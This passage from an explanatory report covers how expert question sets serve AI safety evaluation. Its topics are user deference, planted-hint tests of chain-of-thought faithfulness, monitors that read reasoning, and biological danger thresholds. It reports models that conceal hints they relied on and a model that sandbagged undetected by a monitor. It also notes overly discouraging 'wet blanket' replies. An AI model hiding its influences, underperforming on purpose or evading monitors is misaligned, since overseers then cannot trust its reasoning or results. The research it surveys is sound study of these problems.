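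Longer reasoning takes more time and computing power, and the evidence that it reduces deference is mixed. On MedMisBench, a higher reasoning setting helped some models slightly and made others worse. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model built to reason before it answers, fell from 79% to 27% on FinanceBench when the profile conflicted with the answer key. Reasoning probably helps most when the model can check the user's claim, as it can in algebra. Otherwise, a longer chain of thought may only produce better arguments for the user's view.

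Developers who control a model's training or internal parts have two more options. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more deferential than it was at the start, though it doesn't remove the deference already there. Chen and colleagues switched off individual attention heads that carry opinions in Llama. This raised accuracy by up to 44% when the prompt contained a wrong opinion, and switching off any one head lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 6%.

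### When the user is right

Tests in which the user is always wrong can't detect a model that disagrees with users who are right, and the main measure in the Meta study has much the same problem. Its test set labels claims as invalid, contested or unverifiable, with no label for plainly correct claims, and the measure counts inappropriate agreement but not unfair criticism of a user. Without a profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The lowest rate could come from judging claims well or from challenging every user.

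Whether a remedy helps depends on how often users are right. Consider an invented remedy that makes a model more stubborn, tested on 1,000 disagreements between the model and its users:

| | Before the remedy | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a user who is wrong | 30% | 10% |
| Accepts a correction from a user who is right | 90% | 60% |
| Errors if users are right in 300 cases | 240 | 190 |
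| Errors if users are right in 700 cases | 160 | 310 |

The remedy for deference reduces errors when users are usually wrong but nearly doubles them when users are usually right. Users may usually be wrong about which drug is safest in early pregnancy, for example. But patients tend to be right about their own symptoms, and clients about their own debts, and the model normally has no other source for these facts.

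Filtering out a user's opinions can also remove relevant facts. Suppose the pregnant woman with Graves' disease writes, "I think I should stay on methimazole, because I reacted badly to propylthiouracil." A filter that removes the whole sentence as a biasing opinion also removes the fact that makes her right. Zhao and colleagues' contrary profiles all contradicted the answer key, so their results don't measure this harm. Switching off attention heads could do similar harm if those heads carry whatever opinion the user states, because the model may then miss a good suggestion as easily as a bad one.

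A better approach is to treat what users report differently from what they conclude. If a patient says her heart races after each tablet, so the dose must be too high, the model should normally accept the symptom but consider other causes. Reports can also be wrong. A client may misremember the interest rate on a loan, so the model can ask him to check his latest statement before it recommends early repayment.

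## How are these question sets used in safety evaluation?

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a document that sets out its test results, risks and safeguards. Expert questions appear in several parts of these cards, and in outside safety research, where they do four different jobs:

| Use | What researchers want to know | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of safe advice | Does the model give correct and complete answers? | A high score |
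| Test of honesty | If a planted hint changes the answer, does the model disclose it? | The model mentions the hint |
| Test of supervision | Can people without the expertise catch the model's mistakes? | People using the model do better than the model alone |
| Warning of danger | Does the model know enough to help someone make a biological weapon? | A score below that of experts |

### Health scores as evidence of safe advice

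The system card for GPT-6 Astra follows its HealthBench scores with a test of factual errors. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users of its earlier models had flagged a mistake. It then measured how often new replies contained any factual error and how often they repeated the flagged mistake. Astra did both less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow little reasoning.

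The two kinds of test complement each other, because a HealthBench rubric can miss a wrong dose that a fact check would catch. But users only flag mistakes they notice, so the flagged conversations probably contain few of the errors that patients are least able to spot. Choosing questions that earlier models failed also favours newer models. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and half of each model's errors are on questions the other gets right. On a set made up of the older model's errors, the older model gets every question wrong and the newer one gets half wrong, although both are equally accurate overall. The bias is smaller if the flagged conversations came from models older than both.

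OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the card for a revised version of ChatGPT's models, adds a set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. A grader model with web access checks the replies for factual errors. The revised Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna improved by slightly more. OpenAI measures both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of replies with at least one wrong claim, which can differ greatly. If 1% of claims are wrong and each reply contains 20 independent claims, about 18% of replies contain an error (1 − 0.99²⁰). Because the set combines three subjects, a large improvement on medical prompts could hide a small one on financial prompts.

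Neither test measures whether the model gives way to a user who disagrees. Anthropic reports sycophancy as a general trait in its assessment of how well a model's behaviour matches the company's intentions. Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more often gives "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Both results are useful because a model can become less agreeable simply by discouraging everyone. But a general measure doesn't show whether the model will correct a patient who is mistaken about her tablets. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro compares the model with others on science questions and factual accuracy, but its main results table has no test of medical or financial advice.

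The Astra card includes a health test with a planted patient opinion. The test measures whether a second model can detect the opinion's influence, not how often the opinion makes the advice worse.

Health and mental health test results inform OpenAI's release decisions but don't settle them. Astra had to pass some alignment tests, which OpenAI calls "blocking", before the company's own staff could use it widely, but OpenAI sets no pass mark for HealthBench scores. In August it released the revised Sol despite a statistically significant decline on simulated conversations about self-harm, because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies during online trials. Trials with real users may well be better evidence than simulations designed to provoke failures, but a rare harmful reply is hard to detect in either. The commentator thezvi observed in *GPT 5.5* that an earlier release had only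 slightly higher HealthBench scores and no improvement in mental health results.

### Planted hints and honest explanations

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text showed what influenced the answer, a doctor or a safety team could read it and discount a bad influence. Expert questions are convenient for testing whether it does, because they have a definite answer key and testers can add a hint that points to a clearly wrong option.

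Like the tests of deference, these tests present the same question with and without a suggestion. Suppose researchers add a hint to the thyroid item that a professor believes the answer is methimazole. If the model switches to methimazole, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. They ignore cases where the answer stays the same, since there is no visible influence to disclose. The model's *faithfulness* rate is the share of changed answers for which it discloses the hint.

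Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six types of hint on questions from MMLU and the science benchmark GPQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so the models hadn't omitted it just to be brief. The researchers also trained models in settings where hints led to higher rewards. The models learnt to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

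*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and found 10,276 answers that had changed to match a hint in the text. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models.

| Content of the hint | Changed answers | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to the second method |
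|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A hidden label gives this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Overall, the models disclosed 69.7% of the hints by the first method and 82.6% by the second. The professor's opinion, the hint closest to deference, shows why the figures differ. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even if the model then makes its own argument for the wrong answer without crediting the professor. A patient would want to know that the model had relied on the opinion, so the lower figure seems more relevant to advice.

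In Young's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of the hints, about twice the rate in Chen's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, and the model may have changed. A faithfulness rate therefore describes a model under one set of hints and one judge, and shouldn't be quoted as a fixed property of the model.

Chance also affects the lowest figure in the table. Each type of hint appeared in 5,976 runs. If 2% of the answers would have moved to the hinted option anyway, about 120 of the 650 changes in the first row were due to chance, and the model had no influence to disclose. Excluding them would raise the rate from 35.5% to about 44%, which is still the lowest. The same correction would hardly affect the professor's row.

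A bigger problem is that users often see only the final answer. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Wrong hints also make commercial chatbots do badly on medical questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 MedQA questions. When the hint was wrong, accuracy fell by 65 percentage points for ChatGPT-5, 69 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. Although Claude disclosed the hint more often, it still chose the hinted option 80% of the time, compared with 74% for ChatGPT and 85% for Gemini.

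In the PARROT test, GPT-5 hardly ever changed its answer to agree with a self-declared expert, so the wording must matter a great deal. A line labelled "Hint" looks like help from whoever set the question. That excuses some of the changed answers, but it doesn't excuse an explanation that presents the answer as a conclusion from the patient's symptoms.

Afolabi and colleagues also removed, one at a time, the facts that each model had cited in its explanation. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which they take as a sign that the explanations didn't reflect how the models had decided. This is much weaker evidence, because exam vignettes usually contain several clues to the same disease, and a doctor who had relied on all of them would keep the diagnosis when one was removed.

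### Can a second model detect the influence?

OpenAI's test with the planted patient opinion adds a monitor, a second model that reads the first model's reasoning and judges whether the opinion influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers the monitor correctly flags multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor with rates of 80% and 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. A monitor that flags every answer scores zero, because it wrongly flags all the uninfluenced ones.

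Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, even when OpenAI compared reasoning texts of similar length. The patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers, however, cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. That is an improvement for patients, who read the answers, but Astra's reasoning is less useful to safety teams that rely on it to detect problems.

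*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, found, more encouragingly, that leading models' reasoning on difficult benchmarks was mostly easy to follow and complete enough for a person to reach the same answer. But reasoning could meet that standard with a full argument for methimazole and still omit the professor's hint that prompted the answer. The paper presents its method as a complement to harsher tests.

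*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that process both images and text and found that when they deferred to the user, they usually did so in both their reasoning and their answer. On average, the rates of deference in the two differed by only 1.39 percentage points after one message and 0.77 over several, so the models rarely reached the right answer in their reasoning and then gave the user's answer instead. Their reasoning may still not attribute a false claim to the user, because a model that has accepted the claim may state it as fact.

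A model might also learn to disclose more about what influenced its answers. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) includes instructions for questions in which a user offers a tentative diagnosis. The model must treat the diagnosis as a suggestion and state whether it guided the answer, agreed with the model's own reasoning or was outweighed by other findings. A model could learn to add such a statement even when it is false, so researchers still need to compare answers with and without the suggestion. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses MedQA, GPQA and MMLU questions with planted hints for this kind of check.

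Reading a model's reasoning is less useful if the model can answer without writing it out. OpenAI gave models expert questions along with unusual instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning ran to roughly 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while Astra managed it in 60.9% of cases. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. This shows that a correct answer can come from work that doesn't appear in the text, although nobody gives such instructions in ordinary use.

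### Supervising a model that knows more than you

GPQA began as a way to study human supervision of AI. David Rein and colleagues published it in 2023 with 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had or were pursuing doctorates in those fields. Other experts in the same field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in hindsight. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the web.

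A physicist with a chemistry question is in roughly the same position as a patient with a chatbot, in that she can read the answer and look things up but can't reliably tell whether it is right. Researchers have the experts' answer key, so they can give her a model's help in different forms, such as one answer with an explanation or a debate between two models, and measure which form helps her accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. A method that works in this setting might later work on questions nobody knows the answer to.

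For the experiment to work, the model has to make mistakes. In Young's tests, the open model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 88.9% without hints on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset. (The experts' 65% isn't a fair comparison, because the subset includes only questions on which the experts agreed with the answer key.) A supervisor who accepted every answer from this model would also score 88.9%. If a careful supervisor caught a third of its 22 or so mistakes but wrongly rejected 2% of its correct answers, she would gain about seven questions and lose about four, raising the score by less than two percentage points. With 198 questions, researchers couldn't distinguish that gain from chance, and they might conclude that careful supervision is no better than accepting every answer.

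Researchers can restore the difficulty by telling the model to argue for a wrong answer half the time. This tests whether people can resist a persuasive falsehood, which is a somewhat different skill from noticing an unintentional error. Otherwise they need harder questions, and few experts can write reliable answer keys for those. GPQA is now used mainly to measure scientific ability and to supply questions for hint tests. A high score shows that a model knows a lot of science, but it was never meant to show that people can use the model safely.

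### When a high score is a warning

In biology, developers also use expert questions to decide whether a model has become dangerous. OpenAI classes a model as "High" capability if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe biological or chemical threat. OpenAI assumes that a major obstacle for novices is practical laboratory skill, so its tests cover why an experiment failed and how to fix it. Human experts' scores serve as the warning level.

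| Test | Questions | Warning level | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical know-how | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

For three of the tests, the level is roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored. For the fourth, on practical know-how, it is the score of the experts' most common answers. Astra exceeded three of the four levels, so OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution.

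In the last column, OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer, whereas the usual marking gives it no credit. It does this because a model trained to refuse may still have the knowledge, and someone might find a way around the refusal. On the practical know-how test, the two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Astra would have needed to know the answer to at least 10 of those 16 to reach the 80% level. That is plausible, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, but the test doesn't prove it.

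The same score can be reassuring in one use and alarming in another. Someone who relies on medical advice needs even the model's weaker answers in ordinary use to be right. Someone who assesses danger wants to know the most the model could do for a determined person who tries many times. Consistent with this, OpenAI ran its safety tests for the August release at the lowest reasoning setting, which most users get, and its capability tests at the highest.

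Outsiders should also doubt the two kinds of results for different reasons. A developer trying to show that its model gives safe advice benefits from a high score, so outsiders should check for contamination and lenient grading. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer benefits from a low score, so they should check whether the model refused, received poor instructions or deliberately underperformed. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, Astra could do so without being caught by a monitor designed to detect this.

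In both uses, the score does not measure what happens when a person works with the model. Participants in Bean's trial did much worse than the models they consulted, and a novice in a laboratory might fail for similar reasons. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies with real people could change its classification. Still, it makes sense to require less evidence to act on a danger than to accept that a model is safe, because unnecessary safeguards do far less harm than a biological attack, while unwarranted trust in medical advice can injure patients.

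Saturation is also a problem here. OpenAI may retire two of the four tests because all strong models exceed the level. After Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 became saturated, thezvi argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that a developer whose model passes every test for a dangerous ability should either assume the model has it or build better tests. This demand is fair, because developers shouldn't ignore a danger when their tests can no longer rule it out.

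Developers also define the warning level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't extend what the company's most capable model could already do. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. To meet the threshold, a model once had to give threat actors significant help, but now it has to be able to replace scarce, world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification in the card and a revision in its policy. "Revision" seems more accurate, since a model could meet the old description and not the new one.

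Developers may still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI released Astra with additional safeguards, and Anthropic (2026) offers one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5, which is for general use, blocks tasks in high-risk areas of biology.

### What outside bodies ask for

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, publishes a safety benchmark called AILuminate. One of its 12 hazard categories is specialised advice, which covers health, finance, law and elections. This category mainly tests whether a chatbot presents itself as a substitute for a qualified professional. A reply could therefore pass with the wrong dose if it tells the user to see a doctor, and a correct reply could fail for leaving that advice out. A good grade is evidence of caution, so it should be read alongside a test of accuracy.

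The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally treats software as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose or treat disease, and the maker has to support its safety and effectiveness for that use. A MedQA or HealthBench score isn't enough by itself. Because the classification depends on intended use, OpenAI's disclaimer about ChatGPT Health matters legally as well as to users. US law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but the exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. Planted-hint tests are relevant to the review requirement because a doctor can't review the basis for a recommendation if the explanation leaves out what produced it.

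The European Union's AI Act sets duties according to risk. Its high-risk category includes many medical devices that use AI, as well as systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. Developers will have to test these systems against measures suited to their purpose and state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. As of October 2026, those duties haven't taken effect. Answering a question about pensions doesn't by itself put a general chatbot in the high-risk category.

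The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, whose developers must evaluate them for "systemic" risks. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice names four of these risks for every developer to assess: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It accepts question sets as one method of evaluation. Bad medical or financial advice isn't among the four, so for these models European rules give expert questions a clearer role in assessing those risks than in showing that patients can trust a model's answers.
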